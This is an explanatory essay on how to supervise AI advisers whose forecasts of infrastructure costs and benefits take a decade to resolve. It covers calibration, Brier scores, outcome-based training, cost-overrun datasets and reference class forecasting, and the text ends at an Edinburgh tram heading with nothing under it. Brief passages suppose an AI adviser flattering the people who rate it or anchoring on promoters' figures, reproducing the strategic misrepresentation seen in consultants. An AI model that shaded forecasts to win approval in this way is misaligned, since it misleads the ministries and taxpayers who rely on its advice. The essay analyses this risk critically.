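# Supervising AI Advice on Decisions Whose Results Take a Decade to Arrive

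## Why advice about the distant future is hard to grade

Long-horizon advice is advice whose main consequences take about ten years or more to appear. Governments and investors have long paid engineers, economists and traffic consultants for such advice on railways, toll roads and social programmes, and AI models can now give some of it. Supervisors ordinarily compare an adviser's advice with the outcome (the final cost, opening date, traffic, return or policy effect) and then correct or replace the adviser. When the outcome takes a decade, they can make that comparison only after the client has spent the money and the developer has retired the model.

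Suppose a transport ministry asks an AI adviser to choose between two rail lines, one northern and one coastal, either of which would open in ten years. The adviser gives the northern line an 80 per cent chance of costing £2 billion or less, a figure that planners call its P80 budget. It also forecasts passenger numbers for both lines and recommends the northern one, and the minister agrees.

A supervisor could grade the forecast, the recommendation or the decision, and the grades may differ. The forecast makes claims about costs, dates and passengers, which the supervisor can compare with the outcome. The recommendation combines those claims with a view of what matters, such as how many saved hours justify demolishing a street, so an adviser could forecast both lines perfectly and still recommend the worse one. The minister makes the decision, and may have had other information or added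 two stations after reading the advice. If the line then runs over budget, the supervisor can learn little about the adviser from the overrun until someone has worked out whether the forecast, the recommendation or the decision was at fault.

### Good decisions, bad results and the line nobody built

Suppose the northern line has an 80 per cent chance of a net benefit of £1 billion and a 20 per cent chance of a net loss of £500 million, while the coastal line is certain to bring £400 million. The northern line's expected benefit is 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 500 = £700 million, so a ministry that can absorb the loss should build it. There is a 20 per cent chance that the ministry will end up £900 million worse off than if it had built the coastal line, but that result would not make its decision any less sound.

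People tend to judge a decision by its outcome even when they are told the odds. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 undergraduates short descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one, a physician performs a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life expectancy by five years, but that kills 8 per cent of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Twenty students is a small sample, but the effect also appeared in the paper's monetary gambles. Students whom the researchers asked about it said that outcomes should not affect their ratings, but then rated decisions higher when they turned out well.

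Outcomes can still help a supervisor judge advice. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is fair evidence against a decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew, especially if the decision maker has a motive to mislead the judge about it. Over a run of similar decisions, everyone can also learn the true odds from the results. Both points apply to an AI adviser, because its supervisors can read its stated reasons but cannot be sure that those reasons produced the advice.

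The recommendation is also hard to grade because it compared two lines, and only one will ever be built. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, a name they credit to Holland (1986). Stef van Buuren's textbook section *Problem of causal inference* illustrates it with a patient called Joyce, who gets the standard treatment and lives another four years. With the new surgery she would have died after one, but nobody learns that. Medical researchers address the problem by giving each treatment to many patients and comparing the averages. A ministry with one corridor and one budget cannot make that comparison, so any verdict on the rejected coastal line is itself a forecast.

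Computer games are a rare exception, because a saved position can be replayed to the end. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) describes a system that does this for Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation, and records how each game ends. The replays exposed many positions where the current score was a misleading guide to the final result, and off-the-shelf language models acting as judges had difficulty recognising them. Grading a railway on how well it looks in its second year could mislead the ministry in the same way, and the ministry cannot replay the decision to check.

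### Scoring a probability

Forecasts are the easiest part of the advice for a supervisor to grade, but a single forecast is still hard to grade. If the adviser gave the northern line an 80 per cent chance of staying within £2 billion and it cost £2.3 billion, the adviser may have been wrong, or this may have been the one case in five. The usual standard is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives many events an 80 per cent chance, about 80 per cent of them happen. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a forecast of 0.7 is calibrated only in aggregate, and that some 30 per cent of such events should fail to happen.

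The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. For example, if the forecasts are about whether each of ten projects will stay within budget, and eight do, those eight results are coded 1 and the other two 0.

- An adviser who said 0.8 for all ten scores (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16.
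- An adviser who said 0.95 for all ten scores (8 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.95²) / 10 = 0.1825. The two confident misses cost more than the eight confident hits gain.
- An adviser who said 1.0 for five projects, all of which held, and 0.6 for the other five, of which three held, scores (3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.12.

The advisers who scored 0.16 and 0.12 are both perfectly calibrated on these ten projects. The second adviser scored better because they could also tell the safe projects from the doubtful ones, an ability a ministry needs when choosing between two lines.

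If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q, so the honest report is the best one. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, rely on this property when they train forecasting models, because it means the score rewards the right probability even though nobody ever observes that probability.

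Good calibration seems to depend on practice with quick feedback. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1977) reviewed studies in which people gave ranges that they were 98 per cent sure contained some quantity. The true value typically fell outside these ranges more than 25 per cent of the time, instead of the expected 2 per cent or so. People missed more often when they knew less about the subject. They missed on 28 per cent of their ranges for the distance from New Delhi to Peking, but on 15 per cent for London to Tel Aviv, which is about as far. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were the exception, and their ranges were right almost exactly as often as they said. Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to repetition and to feedback after every forecast, both of which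 the rail adviser lacks.

### Why the errors lean one way

Across thousands of completed projects, cost overruns outweigh underruns, whereas the two would roughly cancel if forecasts were merely imprecise. Researchers have two main explanations. Optimism bias is an unintended tendency to expect lower costs, shorter schedules and larger benefits than experience warrants. Strategic misrepresentation is deliberately favourable forecasting, meant to win approval or funding. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, treats them as complements, with optimism bias explaining more where political pressure is low and misrepresentation explaining more where it is high. He rejects bad data and poor models as the main cause because honest technical errors should centre on zero and shrink as methods improve, and he finds neither pattern. The argument is strong but not conclusive.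 An agency that always approves the lowest of several honest, noisy estimates will also see overruns on average, because the lowest estimate is often too low.

Kahneman and Tversky observed that planners focus on the details of their own project and neglect how similar projects turned out. This produces the optimism bias they named the planning fallacy. A building opens on time only if deliveries arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but ten independent mishaps with a 5 per cent chance each leave a 40 per cent chance of at least one. Kahneman and Tversky called forecasting from a project's own details the internal approach (later the inside view) and forecasting from the results of similar projects the external approach (later the outside view). In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue that decision makers fall into the inside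 view because they treat each problem as unique, and so anchor their predictions to plans and scenarios.

Flyvbjerg recounts that Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, whose members estimated that they needed between 18 and 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken. He said that about 40 per cent had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in under seven years. The team continued anyway and finished eight years later. People often read too much into this anecdote. In *McKinsey Quarterly*, Kahneman called the accuracy of the outside view in this case "surely a fluke", and he claims only that a well-chosen class of past cases gives a roughly correct estimate. Even that is harder for long-horizon advice, because the cases with known results are old. A railway whose results are known today,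 for example, was planned ten or twenty years ago, under different prices and rules.

Incentives alone can produce strategic misrepresentation, without any faulty thinking. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes a chain in which taxpayers rely on a state government, which relies on a local government, which relies on consultants who want to be hired again. Each party knows more than the one it reports to, and elections usually come before results. In the paper's example, the Sydney Opera House, the premier of New South Wales published a low budget and rushed to start construction before an election. The architect's son later said that the published figure was an eighth of the real budget, which would mean that politics caused most of the famous overrun.

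An AI adviser could develop either fault. If a model is given only the promoter's business case, its forecast starts from the inside view, anchored on the promoter's figures. If its developers adjust it based on whether clients like its advice, they recreate the consultant's incentive, even if no one intends to deceive.

### Training on rewards, and the reward that comes too late

Developers would most like to use outcomes when adjusting the model during training. A language model produces text by drawing each word from a set of probabilities, which are determined by billions of internal numbers called parameters. In reinforcement learning, the developer has the model answer the same question several times, scores each answer, and changes the parameters slightly to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. After many thousands of repetitions, the model's typical answer has changed.

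A forecast's score can be its Brier score with the sign reversed, which is the reward used in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025). Suppose a model forecasts the same event four times, giving it chances of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the event happens. The rewards are −0.01, −0.09, −0.25 and −0.49, with an average of −0.21. Training then weights each attempt by its reward's difference from that average, which is +0.20 and +0.12 for the two higher forecasts and −0.04 and −0.28 for the others. The update pushes the model towards 0.9 even if 0.6 was the best estimate on the evidence. These pushes balance out at the right probability only across many events, some of which don't happen. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) identifies the same weakness, that a lucky guess can earn a reward that a well-supported forecast misses.

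The method needs many outcomes soon. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most literal version. At 8 p.m. the system asks a model about events due the next day, and stores its answers and the searches behind them. At 8:30 the following evening it looks up what happened, fills in the rewards and updates the model. The software could wait ten years instead, but it would then be updating a model that nobody runs any more. If a railway opened in late 2026 on advice given in late 2016, the results would be used to grade an adviser older than the transformer, the design on which today's language models are based.

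Developers can avoid the wait by training on events that are already over. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Future-as-Label* with 5,120 questions. They gave the model only news from before each forecast date and chose events that resolved after the model's own training text ended. Those events took from days to several weeks to resolve. The method does not work for a railway that takes a decade to go from approval to opening. If the line opened last month, a model whose training text ended last year may have absorbed nine years of news about its delays, and it would draw on that news in a forecast supposedly made at approval.

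Ye and colleagues scored forecasts made on several dates before the same event, which gave them 3,965 training tasks from 1,028 events. This method helps when outcomes are scarce, but not when there are none.

It is tempting to grade advice by approval instead of outcomes, because approval is available immediately. The position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that a model can win approval by producing whatever the rater likes, but that flattery doesn't affect outcomes, so a model graded on outcomes can exploit only the gap between the outcome and its measurement. In the ministry's case, the rater is a minister who may want a railway before the next election.

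### How many finished railways it takes

Suppose the ten years have passed and the results are known. One adviser's P80 budgets hold 80 per cent of the time, as they should, while another's hold only 60 per cent. A supervisor wants a test that wrongly flags the good adviser at most 5 per cent of the time and correctly flags the bad one 80 per cent of the time.

Among n independent projects, the share that stays within budget varies around its true value p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). That is 0.4/√n for the good adviser and 0.49/√n for the bad one. The normal approximation puts the alarm line 1.645 standard deviations below 0.8, which limits false accusations to 5 per cent, and 0.842 standard deviations above 0.6, which catches the bad adviser 80 per cent of the time. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives

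n = [(1.645 × 0.4 + 0.842 × 0.49) / (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 28.6,

or 29 completed projects. In practice the supervisor raises the alarm if 19 or fewer of the 29 stay within budget. Exact binomial arithmetic bears this out, with just under 5 per cent false accusations and a catch rate of about 79 per cent.

The calculation that gives twenty-nine projects, a number that seems manageable for a national transport agency, assumes that the projects succeed or fail independently. Projects built in the same decade face the same wages, steel prices and interest rates, and one burst of inflation can push many of them over budget together. Let r be the correlation between any two projects' results. The variance of the share then grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, so n projects provide only as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. As n increases, that effective number approaches a ceiling of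 1/r. At r = 0.05, a correlation that would be hard to notice, the ceiling is 20.

| Completed projects | Effective number at r = 0.05 | Chance of catching the 60 per cent adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 12.1 | about 53% |
| 100 | 16.8 | about 63% |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | about 68% |
| No limit | 20 | about 69% |

In the last column, the rate of false accusations is still 5 per cent and the normal approximation is the same, though it is less accurate here because a shared shock does not average out. The supervisor never reaches the 80 per cent target, no matter how many project results arrive.

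An AI adviser could set a thousand P80 budgets in an afternoon, but that would not by itself solve the shortage. All thousand projects would go through the same decade of prices, and any systematic mistake in the model would affect all of them, which raises r further. Measuring costs at constant prices removes the effect of general inflation, but not of price rises specific to construction. Drawing projects from several countries lowers r. Spreading their start dates also lowers it, but each later start delays the final assessment by the same number of years.

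## What completed projects show about cost and benefit forecasts

Projects from one country and decade share too many shocks to test a forecaster well, but researchers can pool results from many countries and decades. Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl did this in 2002 with 258 transport projects in 20 countries, spanning 70 years. They included every project for which they could find reliable figures. For each, they compared the final construction cost with the estimate decision makers had when they formally approved the project, adjusting both for inflation.

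*Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) reports that 86 per cent of the projects had cost overruns, and the average overrun was 28 per cent. *Truth and Lies About Megaprojects* (Flyvbjerg, 2007) breaks the average down into 44.7 per cent for 58 rail projects, 33.8 per cent for 33 bridges and tunnels, and 20.4 per cent for 167 roads. The lecture also reports that passenger numbers on 25 rail lines averaged 51.4 per cent below forecast. Traffic on 183 roads averaged 9.5 per cent above forecast, though half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20 per cent in either direction.

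The collection grew to 806 projects by 2012 and to 2,062 by 2016. Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, analyse the larger set, which covers 104 countries from 1927 to 2013 and adds dams, power plants and buildings. They kept the approval-date estimate and the constant prices. They counted benefits in the planners' own units, such as passengers, and usually for the first year of operation only. They threw out about a quarter of the cost data and half of the benefit data, often because nobody had recorded which year or price level the figures referred to. Only 327 of the 2,062 investments have figures for both costs and benefits.

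| Type | Projects with cost data | Average cost against estimate | Projects with benefit data | Average benefits against forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 243 | +96% | 84 | −11% |
| Bus rapid transit | 6 | +41% | 4 | −58% |
| Rail | 264 | +40% | 74 | −34% |
| Tunnels | 48 | +36% | 23 | −19% |
| Power plants | 100 | +36% | 23 | −6% |
| Buildings | 24 | +36% | 20 | −1% |
| Bridges | 49 | +32% | 26 | −4% |
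| Roads | 869 | +24% | 532 | −4% |
| All | 1,603 | +39% | 786 | −6% |

Two of the paper's figures differ slightly from these rows. In its text, the dam overrun is 85 per cent, which would not produce the overall figure of 39 per cent, and the benefit rows average −8 per cent, not the paper's −6.

The cost results are firmer than the benefit results. As the samples grew, the average cost overruns for rail and roads moved by only a few points, while the rail traffic shortfall shrank from 51 to 34 per cent and average road traffic went from above forecast to below it. Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that appraisals overstate the ratio of benefits to costs by between 50 and 200 per cent, depending on the type of project, and call such appraisals worse than worthless. The averages in the table support this for rail, where dividing the cost figure by the traffic figure gives an overstatement of 112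 per cent (1.40/0.66 = 2.12). For roads, which make up more than half of the cost data, the same calculation gives only 29 per cent (1.24/0.96 = 1.29).

Flyvbjerg and Bester found that in about 80 per cent of investments, extra benefits did not make up for extra costs. The economist Albert Hirschman had suggested that planners underestimate benefits as well as costs, so that the two errors cancel. This happened with Denmark's Great Belt bridge, which cost 45 per cent more than its estimate but had benefits 90 per cent higher than forecast.

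### How the starting estimate changes the overrun

Suppose a city builds a tram line. Its expected cost is £500 million in the early business case, £700 million when the council approves the line, and £800 million once the contracts are signed. The final cost is £840 million, with all figures in the same year's prices.

| Starting estimate | Amount | Overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Early business case | £500m | 68% |
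| Council approval | £700m | 20% |
| Signed contracts | £800m | 5% |

If prices rose by 25 per cent between approval and payment, the city's accounts would show £1,050 million spent, and a newspaper comparing this with the approved £700 million would report an overrun of 50 per cent. Cantarelli, Molin and colleagues (2013), in *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects*, name the mixing of cash and constant prices as the main reason average overruns differ between studies. Even Flyvbjerg's figures for the Channel Tunnel differ, from a doubling of the cost in his 2007 lecture to an overrun of 80 per cent in real terms in his later overview, *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014).

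Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, shows how much measured overruns in Sweden depend on which estimate they are measured from. He followed all the projects that entered the national transport plans from 2010 onwards, so his results do not depend on which projects had good records. On average, a project's estimated cost rose by almost 60 per cent between its first appearance in a plan and the point where it was ready to start. But for all 276 projects that Sweden finished between 2004 and 2022, final costs averaged only 4 per cent above the estimate at the government's go-ahead, and the median overrun was 1 per cent.

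Sweden hardly has an overrun problem if overruns are measured from the approval date, as in the 2002 study. But the government rarely drops a project once it has entered the plan, so in practice it chooses projects using the early estimates, before the 60 per cent rise. Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own data. They measure overruns from formal approval, although the real decision often comes much earlier, and say that overruns measured from the real decision are substantially higher.

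The choice of price index also makes the Swedish figures look better. Eliasson adjusted costs with an index of construction prices, which rose about 20 per cent more than prices in general between the 2010 and 2022 plans, so a project with no overrun on his measure could still cost taxpayers a fifth more in real terms.

### What a tripled cost does to an average

Denver International Airport cost three times its estimate, an overrun of 200 per cent. Suppose a ministry builds ten projects, each estimated at £1 billion, and one of them also overruns by 200 per cent. The other nine have overruns of −5, 0, 0, 5, 10, 10, 15, 20 and 35 per cent.

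The median overrun is 10 per cent. Eight of the ten projects have overruns of 20 per cent or less, so a budget of £1.2 billion for each is a P80 budget. The mean overrun is 29 per cent, but it would be 10 per cent without the project whose cost tripled. If that project had instead overrun by 1,400 per cent, as the Sydney Opera House did, the mean would be 149 per cent. The median and the P80 would not change, because neither depends on the size of the largest overrun.

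Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend the median for a client who accepts an even chance of an overrun, the mean for a ministry that funds many projects, and the P80 for a cautious client with only one. In the ten-project example, the P80 is lower than the mean, so a ministry that gives every project its P80 budget sets aside £12 billion but spends £12.9 billion, even though eight of the ten projects stay within budget, as intended.

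Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when extreme results are much more common than in the bell-shaped normal distribution. One measure of this is kurtosis, which uses the fourth power of each result's distance from the mean, so extreme cases dominate it. The normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Flyvbjerg and Bester calculated 6.5 for their benefit data and 724 for their cost data. Among 1,603 projects, a value of 724 is possible only if one project accounts for at least 45 per cent of the variance (724/1,603 ≈ 0.45). A smaller sample that happened to miss that project would give a very different picture of the risk.

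Changes in the Swedish estimates are distributed similarly. Estimates rose by almost 60 per cent on average before construction, but for half of the projects the rise was 20 per cent or less, and the most common change was close to zero. Eliasson infers that early estimates reflect a project's most likely cost. An adviser could therefore give an honest and accurate estimate of the most likely cost, and a client who budgeted on it would still run short on average.

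### The dispute with Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui

In 2018 the construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui published a critique of the 2002 study. They called its findings "fake news" and accused Flyvbjerg's team of cherry-picking data. Flyvbjerg and thirteen colleagues replied in a nearly as harsh tone in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui object that the 258 projects do not represent transport projects in general, and calculate that a proper sample needed 383. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that in 2002 they had already called the sample unrepresentative. They think it understates overruns, because well-run projects keep better records and managers of bad ones may withhold theirs. They also point out that population size hardly affects the sample size needed when the population is much larger than the sample.

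They are right about the 383. But they also argue that any sample size is adequate if the result is statistically significant, and significance only rules out chance. It cannot correct for projects that never entered the sample. Their account of which projects are missing is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The sample may also be biased in the opposite direction, because scandals attract auditors and researchers draw on auditors' reports. *Different Cost Performance* (2013), a Dutch study, instead used a fixed rule and aimed to include every Dutch transport project that cost more than €20 million and finished after 1980. Even then, some records were missing, and for tunnels and bridges the researchers relied partly on interviews, which may have made those projects look better than they were.

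The critics' rival evidence is weak. They cite five studies of US state highways, whose projects cost between about $1 million and $5 million on average, compared with $349 million in the 2002 sample. They also cite a larger dataset from the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, in which only 34 per cent of 542 projects had overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that the institute assumed no early overruns for the 68 per cent of its projects that lacked early cost data, and that it removed 56 projects with very large overruns as outliers. Love himself found overruns on 55 of 58 Australian projects in an earlier study. The critics have a better case when they ask for the 2002 data to be public. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree in principle, but say that sources often insist on non-disclosure agreements, which limits how far outsiders can check the results.

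Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer to measure cost overruns from the contract price and argue that measuring from the estimate at approval inflates them. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that the contract baseline is for measuring how well the builder kept to the price, while the approval baseline is for measuring how well informed the decision makers were. That reply is convincing, and the relevant baseline for judging advice is the estimate at approval, or an earlier estimate if the real choice was made earlier.

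Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui explain overruns mainly by complexity and changes in scope. A city may add stations or discover bad ground, so the finished line differs from the one planners priced. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that such changes raise costs but deny that they are the root cause. They argue that planners know projects change but keep allowing too little for it, which is itself a bias. The two sides could make progress if they knew what each change had cost. That is hard to find out, at least in Sweden, where, according to Eliasson, planning documents rarely if ever give the cost of the additions and removals they list.

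### Overruns without optimism or lies

Flyvbjerg argues that honest errors should centre on zero. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) prove in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* that this argument fails when a government selects projects partly based on the estimates.

Suppose an agency can build any one of three bypasses, each of which would cost £100 million. Its engineers estimate each bypass at either £80 million or £120 million, with equal probability. The agency picks the bypass with the lowest estimate, which will be £80 million unless all three estimates are £120 million, and that happens one time in eight. If the agency repeats this many times, 87.5 per cent of its bypasses will run over budget and the average overrun will be about 20 per cent, even though its engineers were neither optimistic nor dishonest. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest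 bidder tends to be the one who overvalued the prize.

The effect is weaker when the candidates differ in true cost, because the best project often wins despite the errors. To estimate how large it might be in practice, Eliasson and Fosgerau used 461 projects that had competed for places in a Swedish investment plan. They treated the recorded costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors, and selected the 100 projects with the best estimated ratio of benefits to costs. Errors with a standard deviation of 30 per cent produced average overruns of about 15 per cent, and a standard deviation of 50 per cent produced about 30 per cent. Selection alone could therefore account for an average overrun like the 28 per cent reported in 2002. A stricter threshold for approval makes the apparent bias larger. The selected projects were still much better on average than projects picked at random,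 which counts against the claim that such appraisals are worse than worthless.

Eliasson and Fosgerau do not deny that some forecasters lie, and interviews provide direct evidence that some do. The American planning scholar Martin Wachs interviewed a planner who had repeatedly raised passenger forecasts and lowered cost estimates to satisfy a local politician seeking a federal grant. A British planner told interviewers working with Flyvbjerg, "You will often as a planner know the real costs", and explained that high costs reduce the chances of national funding. These interviews show that misrepresentation happens, but not how much of the average overrun it causes. By 2021 Flyvbjerg and Bester accepted that selection could skew the data even if every estimate was honest, though they still attributed the pattern to bias. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a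 post truth era*, continued to reject the planning fallacy as an explanation and attributed the evidence for it to "methodological artifacts".

Data on completed projects establish that large public projects usually cost more than their estimates. In the studies that Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed, between 52 and 95 per cent of projects ran over. The worst overruns are also far larger than the worst underruns, and there is little doubt that rail passenger forecasts have been too high. The typical size of an overrun is much less certain. Eliasson cites averages ranging from 8 per cent for Norwegian roads to 135 per cent for roads funded by US development aid. Researchers also do not know how much of the overrun comes from optimism, lying, selection or added scope. Data on more completed projects would not answer that question, because researchers lack evidence on the projects that governments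 rejected and on how much each change cost.

### Missing projects and missing benefits

A project that a government rejects has no final cost to compare with its estimate. The same is true of a project that the government abandons halfway, even though it may have already spent a great deal on it. Data on overruns in completed projects therefore leave out some of the worst failures, along with any good projects that governments rejected because the estimates looked too high.

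The benefit data have a different gap because they measure first-year use, which is a small part of what a railway delivers over several decades. Passengers may also take time to change their habits. Flyvbjerg and Bester defend the measure by arguing that projects with a poor first year tend to stay below forecast. For example, more than five years after the Channel Tunnel opened, it had 45 per cent of the train passengers forecast for its opening year, and traffic had still not caught up after 20 years. However, they have later figures for only some projects, so this defence rests on less data than the main results.

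The datasets also don't measure wider effects, such as higher property values near a station. Flyvbjerg and Bester argue that these effects should be roughly proportional to traffic, so a forecast that overstates traffic overstates them too. That is reasonable for a commuter line, but less so for a dam that also prevents floods. The cost data cover construction but leave out decades of operation and maintenance.

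### Using the data to audit an AI adviser

An auditor can use these records before any of the adviser's own projects have finished. Suppose an AI adviser has forecast the final costs of 50 rail lines in several countries, all close to approval, and its forecasts average 10 per cent above the promoters' estimates. The 58 rail projects in the 2002 study cost an average of 44.7 per cent more than their promoters had estimated, with a standard deviation of 38.4 percentage points. If the overruns on any two of the 50 lines have a correlation of 0.05, the 50 lines provide as much information about the average as 14.5 independent ones, and their average overrun should vary by about 38.4/√14.5 ≈ 10 points. The historical average is also uncertain by about 5 points, so the combined uncertainty is about 11. The adviser's average is 34.7 points below the historical one, about three times that uncertainty,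 which gives the auditor good reason to suspect that the adviser's forecasts tend to be too low.

The adviser might still have a good answer if, for example, the promoters have already added an allowance for overruns, as Britain's Department for Transport now requires. The calculation also uses a normal approximation, which is tolerable only because the rail results vary less than most. For bridges and tunnels, the standard deviation was almost twice the average overrun.

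The auditor also has to allow for selection, because the historical averages come from projects that won approval. An adviser that estimates the cost of every candidate line before the ministry chooses need not add as much to each estimate as those averages suggest. When the approved lines open, even an honest adviser will seem to have been biased towards low estimates, because the ministry will have favoured the lines whose costs the adviser happened to underestimate. To estimate the size of this effect, the auditor also needs the forecasts for the rejected lines, each with its date and price level.

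For a single line, the same 34.7-point gap is less than one standard deviation, which is within the ordinary spread of results. The adviser may have noticed that this line runs along an old track bed and needs no tunnels, or it may have copied the promoter's optimism. The auditor can't tell which from the historical average. Correcting the estimates for bias would not test the recommendation either, because adding 45 per cent to both the northern and the coastal line would not change which one is cheaper.

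## Britain's reference class forecasts since 2003

Reference class forecasting is a routine for taking the outside view. Planners place a new project in the distribution of outcomes of comparable completed projects and adjust its estimate before anyone approves it. Britain was the first country to require the method. In 2003 the Treasury told departments to correct their estimates for optimism using data from past projects. In 2004 the Department for Transport published uplifts, calculated by Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi, for different kinds of transport project. An uplift is the percentage planners add to a base estimate to reach a chosen chance of staying within budget. Flyvbjerg reports that he and his colleagues had earlier reviewed several hundred transport forecasts and found none that used the method.

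### From a base estimate to a budget

Suppose a planned rail line has a base estimate of £1 billion, which covers the works but includes no allowance for risk. The planner first chooses a class of completed projects that is large enough for statistics and similar enough to the new line for comparison. For the department's 2020 update, the consultancy Oxford Global Projects assembled a class of 355 rail projects dating from 1964 to 2011, of which 18 were British (*Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, 2020). The firm's database grew out of Flyvbjerg's.

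Next, the planner calculates how far each project's final cost exceeded its base estimate, at constant prices, and sorts the results into a distribution. About seven in ten of these rail projects ran over. The median overrun was 19 per cent, and 80 per cent of the projects had overruns of 60 per cent or less.

The planner then places the new line in that distribution. British planners normally treat a project as a typical member of its class. Kahneman and Tversky had proposed moving the forecaster's own guess towards the class average by an amount that depends on how well such guesses have predicted past results. Suppose an engineer expects the line to overrun by 10 per cent, and the class average is 30 per cent. The forecast stays at 10 per cent if earlier guesses of this kind had a correlation of 1 with the results, becomes 20 per cent if the correlation was 0.5, and becomes 30 per cent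 if it was zero. The standard British uplifts in effect assume a correlation of zero, unless the promoter can produce evidence of doing better.

The client now decides how much risk to accept. On a £1 billion estimate, a ministry that accepts an even chance of an overrun adds 19 per cent and budgets £1.19 billion. If it will accept only a one-in-five chance, it adds 60 per cent and budgets £1.60 billion, which is £410 million more. For economic appraisals, Oxford Global Projects recommends adding the average overrun, which is 30 per cent by its calculation after discarding the top and bottom 5 per cent of projects. This choice is doubtful because the discarded projects include the worst overruns, which raise the average cost of a whole programme. A ministry that allowed £1.30 billion for every line would probably still run short.

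The planner has to add the uplift to a base estimate that excludes any allowance for risk. If the promoter of a £1 billion project had already included 15 per cent for risk, adding a 60 per cent uplift to the resulting £1.15 billion would give £1.84 billion and count the same risk twice. Even Flyvbjerg misapplied the 2004 rail uplifts. In an example meant to give an 80 per cent chance of staying within budget, he raises the budget for a £300 million metro to £504 million, which is the result of the 68 per cent uplift for a 90 per cent chance. The uplift for an 80 per cent chance is 57 per cent, which gives £471 million.

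The uplift also depends on how far planning has gone. The 60 per cent applies at the full business case, when the government decides whether to build. The figure is 77 per cent at the outline business case and 121 per cent at the strategic outline case, the earliest of the three. The median stays at 19 per cent throughout. Oxford Global Projects explains that most projects' estimates barely change during planning, while a minority go through large changes of scope. But the earlier stages add the same 17 and 61 percentage points for rail, roads, buildings, and bridges and tunnels. This suggests that the consultants estimated the effect of planning stage once and applied it to every class. If so, the early rail figures rest on much less evidence about railways than the sample of 355 projects implies.

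### Which projects belong in the class

The same £1 billion estimate produces different budgets in different classes.

| Class | Projects | P50 budget | P80 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail, 2004 guidance | 46 | £1.40bn | £1.57bn |
| Rail, 2020 update | 355 | £1.19bn | £1.60bn |
| British rail only, 2020 | 18 | £1.12bn | £1.68bn |
| Bridges and tunnels, 2020 | 117 | £1.20bn | £1.62bn |
| Roads, 2020 | 977 | £1.16bn | £1.47bn |

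Between 2004 and 2020, the typical overrun in the rail reference class fell from 40 to 19 per cent, mostly because the consultants had data on more projects. The 80th percentile hardly changed. A ministry that used the older class would have set its P50 budget £210 million higher for the same railway.

A British ministry might prefer the British rail class, but it contains only 18 projects, and Oxford Global Projects considers fewer than 20 too few. An estimate from 18 projects is imprecise, because a 97 per cent confidence interval for the 80th percentile runs from the eleventh-smallest overrun to the largest. The firm recommends the international class instead, because its tests found no significant difference between British and foreign rail overruns. That result is weak support, since tests with only 18 British projects could miss a large difference. For roads, the firm had 202 British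 projects, and three of the four tests it reports found a difference in costs, so it recommends a separate British class. The 80th percentile overrun in that class is 37 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for roads everywhere.

Some direct evidence suggests that a narrow class works better. In 2016 Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared four classes, from construction projects in general down to similar jobs by the same company, and the narrowest gave the most accurate cost forecasts. It also beat Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws possible risks at random thousands of times and adds up their costs, and earned value management, which extrapolates from the work done and the money spent so far. It beat these conventional methods only when the class was very similar to the new project. Oxford Global Projects describes the study as a test on 56 construction projects, while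 Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, say it used data from a single one. The narrowest class consisted of office finishing works, which a company may do dozens of times, whereas no ministry has dozens of recent, similar railways to compare.

Someone therefore has to use judgement in choosing the class, and a promoter who dislikes the answer from one class can look for another.

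### The Edinburgh tram

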